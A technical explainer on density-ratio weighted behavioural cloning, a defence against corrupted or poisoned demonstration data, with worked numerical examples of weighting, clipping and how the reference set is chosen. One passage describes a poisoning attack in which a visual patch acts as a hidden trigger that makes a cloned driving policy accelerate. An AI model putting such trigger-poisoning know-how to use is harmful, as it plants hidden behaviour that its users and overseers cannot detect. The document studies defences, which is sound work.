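# Density-ratio weighted behavioural cloning as a defence against corrupted demonstrations

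## Behavioural cloning and how corrupted demonstrations harm it

Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a machine to perform a task by copying recordings of someone doing it. An engineer collects demonstrations, such as logs of people driving a car or guiding a robot arm, and fits a model that predicts what the demonstrator did in each situation. The model then uses these predictions to do the task itself. BC needs no trial and error, which makes it attractive where mistakes are dangerous. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call it the dominant approach to learning from recordings alone in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Its weakness is that the model copies whatever the recordings contain, including errors and data that an attacker has planted.

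Density-ratio weighting is a defence against corrupted demonstrations. The engineer checks a small number of demonstrations, called the reference set, and uses them to estimate how typical each unchecked demonstration is of clean behaviour. More typical demonstrations then count for more in training. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) presents a version for poisoned control data, called Weighted BC. The harm that weighting can repair depends on what BC learns from a bad demonstration, and some kinds of corruption don't affect BC at all.

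### What the cloned policy learns

A demonstration is a sequence of steps. At each step, the state describes the situation (for a car, the camera image and the speed) and the action is what the demonstrator did (the steering angle). Some datasets also include a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. A trajectory is one complete recorded run, which Pandian and Baheri write as a list of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Its value is its average return.

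BC turns the recordings into an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Training looks for the policy with the smallest average negative log-likelihood:

L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over all n recorded steps. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1 at that step; one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. (Pandian and Baheri add up the steps of each trajectory and average over trajectories, which for runs of equal length changes only the scale.)

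When states and actions are few enough to list, the policy that minimises the loss reproduces the frequencies of the recorded actions in each state. If demonstrators brake in 60 of 100 recordings at a certain junction and accelerate in the other 40, the cloned policy brakes there with probability 0.6. If actions are continuous, such as steering angles, and the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action, minimising the loss amounts to minimising squared error. The prediction then becomes the average of the recorded actions, which may be an action no demonstrator took.

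A policy cloned from perfect data still makes mistakes, and one mistake can lead to more. Training covers only states that the demonstrator visited, so a small mistake can take the policy into unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem, usually called compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst case, in which a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states makes as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε at 1% and T at 100, that is a mistake at every step. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches, so an expert must be available during training. Foster and colleagues prove that with the logarithmic loss above, the growth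 can be linear in T, given a deterministic expert, a single policy shared across time steps and a model class that contains the expert. However, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for continuous actions the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially, even in a stable system, though predicting several actions at a time can help. Wrong labels raise the policy's error rate on the demonstrator's states, and these additional errors can compound in the same way.

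### Which kinds of corruption reach BC

Pandian and Baheri corrupt trajectories in four ways. A fifth kind, the run that is bad from start to finish, belongs beside them.

| Corruption | Pandian and Baheri's version | Effect on BC's training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Random noise on every action, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range | Changes the answers |
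| Noisy states | Random noise on every state, at 0.05 of each feature's standard deviation | Changes the inputs |
| Shuffled transitions | Next states in the later part of a run put in random order | None, if the file stores next states separately |
| Altered rewards | Every positive reward made negative | None |
| Whole bad trajectories | Not among their four | Adds wrong answers, new states or both |

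The BC loss uses neither rewards nor next states, so corrupting only those leaves every training pair unchanged. Apart from the randomness of training, BC learns the same policy from the corrupted data as from the clean data. Pandian and Baheri's statement that BC is "less affected" by reward signals is therefore too weak. A defence has no damage to undo in this case, and a claim to have protected BC from altered rewards needs some other explanation.

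Whether corrupted next states harm BC depends on how the dataset is stored. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, point out that when a dataset stores whole trajectories, the next state of one step is the state of the following step. Shuffling next states then pairs actions with the wrong states, and BC trains on those pairs. Pandian and Baheri list next states as a separate part of the trajectory, which suggests that BC would not train on the corrupted ones in their setup. The layout is worth checking before applying the method to other logs. Corrupted rewards do not affect plain BC, but they can do harm if someone selects demonstrations by their return or uses a model such as Decision Transformer, which takes the future return as an input.

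Even corruption of the data that BC uses may do little harm. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to 30% of the recorded steps in a simulated task, and BC's performance fell by only 0.4% on average. This average somewhat understates BC's sensitivity, since two of the four elements they corrupted were rewards and next states, which BC does not use. But BC also has some real resilience, because noise that is equally likely to push an action either way does not change the average action in each state. With enough data, a policy that predicts the average recovers it, unless the errors consistently lean in one direction and so shift the average.

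### Faults, poor demonstrators and attackers

Whether errors cancel depends largely on their source. Accidental causes, such as failing sensors, annotation mistakes and faulty recording systems, often produce roughly random errors, although a miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same way every time.

Poor demonstrators are a different problem, because a person's bad habits are consistent. A driver who always brakes late makes the same mistake at every similar junction. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, give the example of driving logs from electric vehicles, whose drivers vary widely in skill, and warn that treating them all as experts can make the resulting policy unsafe. They describe each demonstrator by the probability, unknown in advance, that a given state and action came from the best policy. In the harder of their two test settings, this probability is between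 0.05 and 0.15 for every demonstrator, so good behaviour is rare throughout the data.

An attacker chooses the corruption for its effect. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) placed a small coloured patch on some of the images in which a simulated racing car was accelerating. They left the actions unchanged, so every label stayed correct. The cloned policy drove about as well as an unpoisoned one until the patch appeared during a race, and then it accelerated. Checking the labels or testing the policy without the patch would not have exposed the problem.

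### Which samples do the damage

Setting hidden triggers aside, the harm from a wrong action depends on where it occurs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, sort samples by whether the expert ever visits the state and whether the action is the one the expert would take:

| | State the expert visits | State the expert never visits |
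|---|---|---|
| Expert's action | Most helpful | In between |
| Some other action | Harmful | In between |

Corrupted demonstrations harm BC only when they show wrong actions in states that the expert visits. A policy that acts correctly in every state along the expert's route never leaves that route, so what it would do elsewhere doesn't affect its return. Li and colleagues make this precise for the case where the bad data contains no states that the expert visits. BC on the pooled data then has the same error bound as reference-only BC, meaning BC trained on the trusted demonstrations alone, so the bad data neither harms nor helps. The bound is of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps in a run and N here counts only the expert trajectories.

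The contamination fraction α, the share of the data that is corrupted, is therefore a poor guide to the damage on its own. If 40% of a driving dataset is bad, the bad part may do little harm if it comes from another city, but it can be ruinous if it shows wrong turns at the junctions the car will meet. The proof, however, covers only a policy that keeps a separate table entry for each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on wrong actions in states that merely resemble the expert's can also worsen its actions in the expert's states.

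For data that does overlap, Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, the later conference version of the same work, bound the loss. Let a fraction α of the pooled trajectories come from a bad policy and the rest from the expert. (Their own symbol, η, stands for the clean share, 1 − α.) The gap in value between the expert and the policy cloned from the pool is then at most of order

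α × (V_expert − V_bad) + |S|H² log(N)/N

with N now counting every trajectory in the pool. More data shrinks the second term towards zero. The first term does not contain N, so collecting ten times as many demonstrations of the same mixed quality leaves it exactly where it was. An upper bound of this kind might simply be pessimistic, but Li and colleagues also construct a problem in which pooled BC really does lose about that much.

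A one-state version of their construction has two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. Over a run of 100 steps, the expert always picks A and collects 100, while the bad policy always picks B and collects 0. With α = 0.4, 60% of the recorded actions are A and 40% are B. If the cloned policy picks A with probability p, its loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. The cloned policy therefore collects 60 on average. This is 40 less than the expert, or α times the difference of 100 between the expert and the bad policy. More trajectories with the same α would not close this gap, because p would still converge to 0.6.

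The figure of 40 assumes that the policy draws its actions at random from the learned probabilities. A controller that always took the likelier action would pick A every time and earn the full 100 until α passed one half, after which it would earn 0. With continuous actions, such as a steering command of +1 for A and −1 for B, a policy that predicts the average would steer at 0.2.

Errors do not compound in this example, because a wrong choice does not lead to a new state. Li and colleagues also analyse a harsher case, in which the expert drives every run but a faulty or hostile recorder replaces the actions in some runs with random ones. The recorded states are still the expert's, so the data does not show where the random actions would lead. The lasting term in their bound becomes αH²(1 − 1/|A|), where |A| is the number of possible actions, so it now grows with the square of the horizon.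 For 100 steps, two actions and α = 0.4, the term is 2,000, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative at that horizon.

Pooling the untrusted data with the trusted data can work better than discarding it. Reference-only BC avoids the lasting term, but its own error can be large when there are only a handful of trusted runs. The lasting term is also small if the untrusted demonstrators are nearly as good as the expert. In Li and colleagues' experiments, pooling beat reference-only BC on one kind of extra data and did worse on another.

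### The idea of weighting

Corrupted samples harm pooled BC because it gives them the same weight as clean ones. Density-ratio weighting multiplies each sample's loss by an estimate of its density ratio, which is its probability under the clean distribution divided by its probability in the untrusted data. In the one-state example, a weight near zero on every B would bring the cloned policy back to A. The two probabilities are unknown, but a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell reference samples from untrusted ones, can estimate their ratio. The engineer needs a trusted sample of good behaviour but doesn't need to describe the corruption.

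Density-ratio weighted behavioural cloning (BC) grew out of work on demonstrations that were of mixed quality rather than deliberately corrupted. Methods from around 2021 either made strong assumptions about the imperfect data or needed the learner to interact with the environment. In 2022, DemoDICE and discriminator-weighted BC (DWBC) avoided that interaction by combining a small expert set with a large unlabelled one. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced importance-sampling-weighted BC (ISW-BC), called WBCU in its first version, which weights each state-action pair by its estimated density ratio. Pandian and Baheri applied the idea to explicit poisoning in October 2025. Their Weighted BC gives each whole trajectory a single weight and keeps the reference set out of policy training. They also call it DWBC in parts of their paper, but it is different from the 2022 method of that name. *How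 to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) builds on the earlier DWBC and ISW-BC, changing how the discriminator is trained so that it works better when expert data is scarce relative to the rest.

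## How the weighting works, from formula to trained policy

Density-ratio weighting relies on importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. The engineer wants the policy's average loss on clean demonstrations but has mostly untrusted ones. Weighting the loss on each untrusted demonstration by that demonstration's density ratio makes the average over untrusted demonstrations equal the average over clean ones.

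### The identity and the largest possible weight

Pandian and Baheri model the untrusted data as a mixture. A trajectory τ comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary corrupted distribution with probability α:

p(τ) = (1 − α) p_clean(τ) + α p_bad(τ)

Let ℓ(τ) be the policy's loss on a trajectory, summed over its steps. The average clean loss is the sum of p_clean(τ) ℓ(τ) over all possible trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(τ) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the untrusted data:

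E_clean[ℓ(τ)] = Σ p(τ) · [p_clean(τ) / p(τ)] · ℓ(τ) = E_p[w\*(τ) ℓ(τ)]

Here w\*(τ) = p_clean(τ) / p(τ) is the exact weight. The division requires that every clean trajectory can also occur in the untrusted data, which the mixture guarantees as long as α is below 1. Setting ℓ to 1 shows that the exact weights average 1 over the untrusted data, which gives a quick check on estimated weights.

The exact weight, p_clean(τ)/p(τ), also has an upper bound of 1/(1 − α), because p(τ) is at least (1 − α) p_clean(τ). The weight reaches this bound on trajectories that the corrupted source never produces. The bound is 1.67 when α is 0.4 and 5 when α is 0.8. Any estimate above the bound must be a discriminator error.

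The two-action example from the previous section shows the identity at work, with runs cut to one step so that a trajectory is a single choice. Call it the disjoint case, because clean demonstrators always choose A and corrupted ones always choose B. With α at 0.4, the exact weights are 1/0.6 = 1.67 for A and 0 for B, so the weighted loss is

−0.6 × 1.67 × log π(A) − 0.4 × 0 × log π(B) = −log π(A)

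which is smallest when the policy always chooses A.

### The three stages of Weighted BC

Li and colleagues point out that estimating the two probabilities separately and then dividing is impractical, because probability densities are hard to estimate in high-dimensional data. The discriminator gives the ratio directly.

Stage one trains it on balanced batches containing equal numbers of reference trajectories (labelled 1) and untrusted trajectories (labelled 0). Its output d is a number between 0 and 1. For a given trajectory, its average loss is −p_clean(τ) log d − p(τ) log(1 − d), and setting the derivative to zero gives

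d = p_clean(τ) / (p_clean(τ) + p(τ)), and therefore d / (1 − d) = p_clean(τ) / p(τ)

The balance matters. With k untrusted trajectories for every reference one, d/(1 − d) would come out k times too small.

Even a perfect discriminator can't classify clean trajectories with certainty, because the untrusted data contains them too. Its ideal output on a trajectory that only the clean source produces is 1/(2 − α), or 0.625 when α is 0.4. A discriminator that outputs 0.99 for such a trajectory has probably overfitted, and the formula would give that trajectory a weight of 99.

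Stage two converts the outputs into weights and limits their range:

w = max(ε, min(d / (1 − d), C)), with ε = 0.001 and C = 2

The cap C applies once d exceeds two thirds. Pandian and Baheri say they clip the weights for numerical stability. They do not rescale the weights after clipping, and they freeze them before training the policy. DWBC, by contrast, trains the discriminator and the policy together.

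Stage three trains a new policy on the untrusted data alone. The loss for each batch multiplies each trajectory's weight by the summed negative log-likelihood of its recorded actions, then averages over the trajectories. Corrupted trajectories stay in the dataset, but each of their steps contributes very little to the gradient.

With a perfect discriminator, clipping changes only B's weight in the disjoint case, raising it from 0 to 0.001. Action A then has a weighted share of 0.6 × 1.67 ≈ 1, and B has 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. The policy therefore chooses A with probability 1/1.0004 ≈ 0.9996.

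### What the cap costs

A cap of 2 is no lower than the ceiling 1/(1 − α) as long as α is at most 0.5. For larger α, the cap reduces any correct weight above 2. How much this matters depends on whether clean and corrupted behaviour overlap.

Suppose clean demonstrators choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, corrupted demonstrators always choose B, and α is 0.8. Action A then makes up 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the untrusted data and B makes up 82%. The exact weights are 0.9/0.18 = 5 for A and 0.1/0.82 = 0.122 for B, which recover A's clean probability of 0.9. Capping the weights at 2 reduces A's total weight from 0.9 to 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, while B's stays at 0.1. The policy therefore chooses A with probability 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78.

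| | Disjoint, α = 0.4 | Disjoint, α = 0.8 | Overlapping, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability of A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Plain BC | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Exact weights for A and B | 1.67 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0.122 |
| Clipped weights for A and B | 1.67 and 0.001 | 2 and 0.001 | 2 and 0.122 |
| Policy with clipped weights | 0.9996 | 0.998 | 0.78 |

The best policy depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. When clean and corrupted data are disjoint, the exact weight is the same for every clean sample, so the cap shrinks them all by the same factor. The corrupted samples stay at the floor and still have negligible influence. When the two overlap, the exact weights differ among clean samples. The cap reduces the large weights, which belong to behaviour that only clean demonstrators show, but doesn't change the small ones, which belong to behaviour that both sources share. In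 the overlapping example, the cap lowers the ratio between the weights of A and B from 41 to about 16.

Overlap also depends on whether the weights apply to single steps or whole trajectories. If the runs in that example had ten independent steps instead of one, a clean run would almost never consist entirely of B, so whole clean runs would be easy to tell from corrupted ones. Weighted BC would then choose A with probability 0.90 despite the cap, and even with two steps per run the probability would be 0.89. This favours weighting whole trajectories when the corruption affects entire runs. ISW-BC weights single steps, where overlap is more common, but it has no cap.

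An average weight below 1 can indicate that the cap is active. In the overlapping example, the average is 0.46 after clipping, when it should be 1. The shortfall of 0.54 is also the clipping term in the method's error bounds. An engineer who has reason to believe that α is at most 0.8 could raise C to 5, but this would give the discriminator's mistakes more influence.

### Thresholds, floors and scale

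A hard threshold, the obvious alternative to soft weights, keeps every trajectory whose ratio exceeds a cut-off, weights those equally and deletes the rest. In the disjoint case, any cut-off between 0 and the clean weight recovers the clean policy, which always chooses A. In the overlapping case, where clean and corrupted demonstrators can both choose B, only graded weights can recover the clean policy. A cut-off between 0.122 and 5 deletes every B, including those chosen by clean demonstrators, so the policy chooses A with probability 1 instead of 0.9. A lower cut-off keeps every trajectory, so the policy chooses A with probability 0.18, as in plain BC.

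Li and colleagues combine the two ideas in a training objective that keeps the graded ratio but sets it to zero below a threshold δ. They introduced δ for their theoretical analysis, which shows that under certain conditions some value of δ separates the good supplementary samples from the bad ones. In practice they set δ to 0, so they delete no samples.

Weighted BC's floor of 0.001 also keeps every trajectory in the training data. This slightly protects clean trajectories that the discriminator wrongly scores near zero, although the policy will learn little from them at a thousandth of normal weight. The floor does equally little harm in the two-action example, where the policy would still choose A with probability 0.95 even with 99% corruption in the disjoint case. It can do much more harm with a large neural network, for reasons explained in the last part of this section.

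Pandian and Baheri leave the weights unscaled "to preserve the absolute scale of trustworthiness". However, the absolute scale does not affect which policy minimises the loss, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not move the minimum. If every trajectory in a dataset had the floor weight, the loss would be a thousandth of plain BC's, and the same policy would minimise it. Smaller weights would normally mean smaller training steps, but they use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels most of the difference. The policy can therefore still learn from a dataset whose weights are all low. The scale does matter if the loss includes a separate penalty on large parameters, because low weights make that penalty relatively stronger.

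Anyone who rescales the weights should divide by the average weight of the whole dataset rather than of each batch. With α at 0.8 and batches of four trajectories, 41% of batches would contain no clean trajectory. Rescaling within such a batch would raise its weights from 0.001 to 1, and the policy would train on corrupted data at full weight.

### Whether the policy should train on the reference set

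Unlike Weighted BC, ISW-BC trains its policy on the reference and untrusted data together and computes the density ratio relative to that combined dataset. Adding the reference trajectories with a weight of 1 is also valid, since they already come from the clean distribution.

Adding the reference samples to the training data helps most when clipping has distorted the other weights. In the overlapping example, the 100 untrusted samples contribute a total weight of 36 for A and 10 for B. Adding 20 reference samples, 18 of A and 2 of B, would raise the totals to 54 and 12, and the policy would choose A with probability 0.82 instead of 0.78. If the engineer leaves the reference samples out of training, they can be used to check the trained policy.

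The choice also determines what happens if the discriminator memorises its training data. Li and colleagues prove that when the discriminator has a separate table entry for each state and action, weighting does not improve on reference-only BC. A pair that appears only in the supplementary data gets a weight of zero, however good it is, and the remaining weights reproduce the frequencies of the reference set. Weighting can therefore help only if the discriminator generalises, giving high scores to unfamiliar demonstrations that resemble trusted ones.

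A discriminator that had memorised both the reference and untrusted sets would leave ISW-BC with a policy based on too little data, but Weighted BC would fail differently. With continuous states, no untrusted trajectory exactly matches a reference trajectory, so the discriminator would give every untrusted trajectory a score near zero. All the weights would then be at the floor, and training would amount to plain BC on the corrupted data, with no defence against the corruption.

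### How much data the weights leave

Weighting reduces the amount of data that effectively shapes the policy. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n, and if one weight is far larger than the sum of the others, the ESS is close to 1. In the disjoint case with α = 0.4, 60 of 100 samples have a weight of 1.67 and the other 40 have a weight of 0.001. The weights sum to 100.04 and their squares sum to 166.7, so the ESS is about 60. This matches the number of clean samples, as expected, because weighting can reduce the influence of corrupted data but cannot make it clean.

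For 100 samples in the overlapping case, the exact weights give an ESS of 22 and the capped weights give 29. The cap therefore makes the policy less sensitive to chance variation in the sample but moves the policy's target from 0.9 to 0.78, so a higher ESS does not necessarily mean a better policy.

The formula is a rough approximation. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 technical report in which Augustine Kong defined the effective sample size by comparing the variance of a weighted estimate with that of an estimate from direct samples. They list the approximations that lead from that definition to the formula and conclude that the formula is hard to defend as an estimate of the original quantity. For example, it does not account for which quantity the engineer wants to estimate, and it can never fall below 1, however poor the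 weighted estimate is.

For Weighted BC, the effective sample size (ESS) is most misleading when every weight is at the floor. A hundred weights of 0.001 have an ESS of 100, the best possible value, even though the discriminator has rejected every trajectory. The average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.001 instead of about 1, so the two numbers should be reported together. ESS should also be calculated over trajectories rather than steps, because the steps within a trajectory share one weight and are not independent samples.

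### When the policy can fit every training pair

So far, the policy has had to compromise between A and B because both occur in the same state. The weights determine how much each one influences that compromise. If the policy can match every recorded action, there is no compromise for the weights to affect.

Consider two nearly identical states. A clean demonstration steers +1 in one of them, and a corrupted demonstration steers −1 in the other. With squared error and the weights from Weighted BC, the loss is

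2 (f(s₁) − 1)² + 0.001 (f(s₂) + 1)²

where f is the policy's predicted action. A flexible enough network can make this loss zero by predicting +1 in the first state and −1 in the second. That solution is the same for any two positive weights. Only a weight of exactly zero would leave the prediction in the second state free to follow its clean neighbour.

Large neural networks can often fit all their training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how weighting affects networks that do. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted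 networks agreed on the label, close to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication from 2025, also found that weights affected predictions early in training.

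*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains why the effect fades. It proves that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, its decision boundary converges to the same place whatever the weights, which affect only the speed of convergence. When the data is not separable, the weights also affect the final solution. The two-action example is not separable, because no policy can give probability 1 to both A and B in one state, so its results hold for a network of any size.

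Policies with continuous actions are usually trained with squared error. For this loss, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that weighted and unweighted training lead to the same predictions, both for linear models with more parameters than samples and for sufficiently wide neural networks. In the linear case, each training step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs, and only one point reachable in this way fits all the data. The proof requires every weight to stay above zero, which weighted BC's floor of 0.001 ensures. A wide enough policy network, trained for long enough, would therefore make the same predictions as plain BC.

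These results describe the end of training, which may be very far off. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove a bound on the distance from the final boundary that contains the term M / log t, where t is the number of training steps and all weights lie between 1/M and M. A weight of 0.001 requires M to be at least 1,000, while log t is only about 14 after a million steps, so the bound guarantees nothing about a run of practical length. Byrd and Lipton's experiments weighted whole classes and did not try giving flipped labels lower weights than correct ones, as a defence against corruption does.

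### Keeping the weights effective

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse a simplified network in which the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the product of its weight and its prominence in the data. They also trained a small image network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. The network took until about step 183 to tell the two rare digits apart without weights, but with weights it had learned all the distinctions fairly evenly by step 70.

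Weights have been used to speed up the learning of rare examples, and the same mechanism should slow the learning of corrupted ones. In plain gradient descent, a sample with a weight of 0.001 could take up to 2,000 times as long to fit as an otherwise similar one with a weight of 2. The delay may be much shorter with Adam, which enlarges the small remaining gradients once the clean samples fit well. The engineer can choose a stopping point by tracking the policy's loss on reference trajectories, ideally ones not used to train the discriminator.

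In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues show that a penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. That was a drawback for them because all their data was worth fitting. With corrupted demonstrations, the policy should fit the bad samples less closely, but the right strength is hard to choose because the same penalty also limits how well the policy fits clean behaviour.

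Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' fading influence to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. For a sample that the classifier gets right by a margin z, the usual logarithmic loss shrinks like e^(−z). Multiplying it by 0.001 has the same effect as adding 6.9 to the margin, a shift that becomes negligible as margins grow during training. If the loss shrinks like 1/z instead, the weight rescales the margin by a constant factor, so its influence lasts. With this change, weighted networks that fitted all their training images were up to 9% more accurate on test images than networks trained with the usual weighted loss.

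The remedy is less suited to corrupted demonstrations. In the experiments, the labels were correct and only the class or group proportions were wrong, so fitting every image did no harm. A policy trained with the modified loss would still reproduce each corrupted action at the state where it was recorded, though it might do so over a smaller region around that state. The modified loss is also designed for classification and does not apply directly to continuous actions.

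Removing low-weight data avoids the problem. When Byrd and Lipton deleted examples of one class instead of reducing their weight, the change in the network's predictions lasted. Weighted BC could do the same by replacing the floor with zero or deleting trajectories below a threshold, but it would then lose rare clean behaviour, as described above.

A compromise is to draw a new dataset once, before training, choosing each trajectory with probability proportional to its weight. In the disjoint case with α at 0.4, a new set of 100 trajectories would contain 0.04 corrupted ones on average. In the overlapping case, with the exact weights, it would keep A and B in their clean proportions of 90 to 10. Redrawing throughout training would be less safe, because every corrupted trajectory would eventually be drawn and the network could learn it. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting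 sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) reports that resampling is statistically equivalent to weighting but can work better when training uses small random batches.

How much the weights affect the trained policy depends on the size of the policy network relative to the data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) notes that earlier experiments found weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Pandian and Baheri's policy network has two hidden layers of 256 units. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state features and 6 action values, that makes roughly 70,000 parameters, while the standard medium-quality dataset for this robot has about a million steps. A network of that size cannot memorise random noise on so many actions, so the weights should keep most of their effect. A camera-based policy with millions of parameters and a few hundred demonstrations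 is far more likely to memorise the noise, which would weaken the effect of the weights.

During training, the engineer can check whether the weights are still working by logging the policy's unweighted loss separately for trajectories at the weight floor and for those with high weights. As long as the policy fits the high-weight trajectories much better, it is not copying the floor-weight ones. If the loss on the floor-weight trajectories starts to fall towards the same level, the policy has begun to learn the corrupted actions, and the engineer should stop training or remove those trajectories.

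## Choosing the reference set and training the discriminator

The examples so far used weights from a perfect discriminator. A real discriminator learns about clean behaviour only from the reference set, so a badly chosen reference set distorts the weights and therefore the policy.

### What the reference set must contain

The formula d/(1 − d) estimates a sample's probability under the distribution that produced the reference set, divided by its probability in the untrusted data. Weighting by this ratio makes the untrusted data resemble the reference set, whether or not the reference set resembles the clean part of the untrusted data. Pandian and Baheri assume that the reference trajectories come from the same distribution as the clean ones, and that no trajectory appears in both sets.

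Corruption in the reference set passes through to the policy. In the disjoint case, only corrupted demonstrators choose B. If α is 0.4 and one reference sample in ten is a B, the ideal weights are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for A and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for B, and the policy chooses B 10% of the time. Any other α between 0 and 1 would give the same 10%, because the weights reproduce the reference set's mixture. It is therefore safer to use fifty carefully checked runs as the reference set than two hundred skimmed ones.

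The reference set must also cover every task, operator and phase of operation that the policy has to learn. If a task never appears there, its ideal weight is zero, and the method treats good demonstrations of it as corruption. If 5% of clean runs show a certain manoeuvre, a random sample of 20 clean runs has a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Picking runs deliberately from each category requires fewer runs but changes the proportions of the categories, which the engineer can restore by weighting the reference samples in the discriminator's loss.

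*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DWBC, describes a problem that arises when the reference set and the untrusted data cover different phases of a run. Suppose the reference set holds only the last parts of expert runs, while the untrusted data mixes the first parts of expert runs with poor demonstrations. The untrusted states all lie near the start, look alike and differ from the reference states. The discriminator can then separate the two sets by position in the run, which does not indicate whether the demonstrator was an expert.

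Their remedy is to give the discriminator an extra input, the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the recorded action. A policy that has begun to imitate the expert assigns higher probability to expert actions, even early in a run. Li and colleagues point out that, with this input, the discriminator's output is no longer guaranteed to estimate a density ratio. A reference set of complete runs avoids the original problem more simply.

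Recording conditions matter for the same reason. Pandian and Baheri suggest taking reference runs from commissioning or supervised operation, when engineers are already watching the system. Such runs may be slower than routine ones or be recorded with a freshly calibrated sensor. A discriminator can use any such difference to reject routine data.

### How large it is in practice

Published reference sets vary widely in size:

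| Experiment | Reference set | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, simulated robots | 1 expert run | 15 runs, or more than 1,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, simulated robots | 1, 4 or 7 expert runs | 1,000 random runs, plus 9, 6 or 3 expert runs |
| Xu and colleagues, simulated robot hand | 10, 40 or 70 expert runs | 1,000 lower-quality runs, plus 90, 60 or 30 expert runs |
| Pandian and Baheri, simulated robots | 20% of expert trajectories | Separate runs, partly corrupted |

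A larger reference set helps more on some tasks than others. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, DWBC scored about 87 on the hopping robot with seven, four or one reference runs. On HalfCheetah, its score fell from 44 to 21 to 3 as the number of runs decreased. Reference-only BC also fell on HalfCheetah, from 25 to 6 to 1, so part of DWBC's drop is due to how little any method can learn from a single run.

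A reference set containing 20 per cent of the data is large. HalfCheetah runs last 1,000 steps, so a million-step dataset holds 1,000 runs, and a fifth of it would be 200 checked runs. BC trained on those alone may already work well enough. Pandian and Baheri also leave the origin of the reference set unclear. They refer to expert trajectories, but the benchmark datasets they name are "medium" ones, which come from a partly trained policy. If the reference runs came from a better policy, the weights would favour skilled runs as well as clean ones.

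### Whole runs or single steps

Scoring whole trajectories, as Weighted BC does, lets weak evidence accumulate over many steps. Suppose clean demonstrators choose action A over action B with probability 0.6 at every step, corrupted ones choose A with probability 0.4, and α is 0.4. The exact weights for single steps are 1.15 for A and 0.83 for B. Over a run of 100 steps, each A multiplies the odds that the run is clean by 1.5 and each B divides them by 1.5. A typical clean run, with 60 As and 40 Bs, is therefore about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) times as probable under the clean source as under the corrupted one. The exact weight is 1.67 for this run and 0.0008 for a typical corrupted run.

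Exact weights for either single steps or whole runs would recover the clean policy. But the ideal discriminator output for single steps is 0.54 for A and 0.45 for B, so a small error can erase the difference. For typical whole runs, the ideal outputs are 0.625 and 0.0008. A run also shows whether each recorded action fits the movement that followed it, which a single state-action pair can't.

Two hundred runs of 1,000 steps give a trajectory discriminator only 200 positive examples, compared with 200,000 for a step discriminator, though neighbouring steps are much alike. Each HalfCheetah step consists of 23 numbers, so a full run has 23,000. A network that took the whole run as input, with 256 units in its first layer, would have nearly six million parameters in that layer alone and could easily memorise 200 runs.

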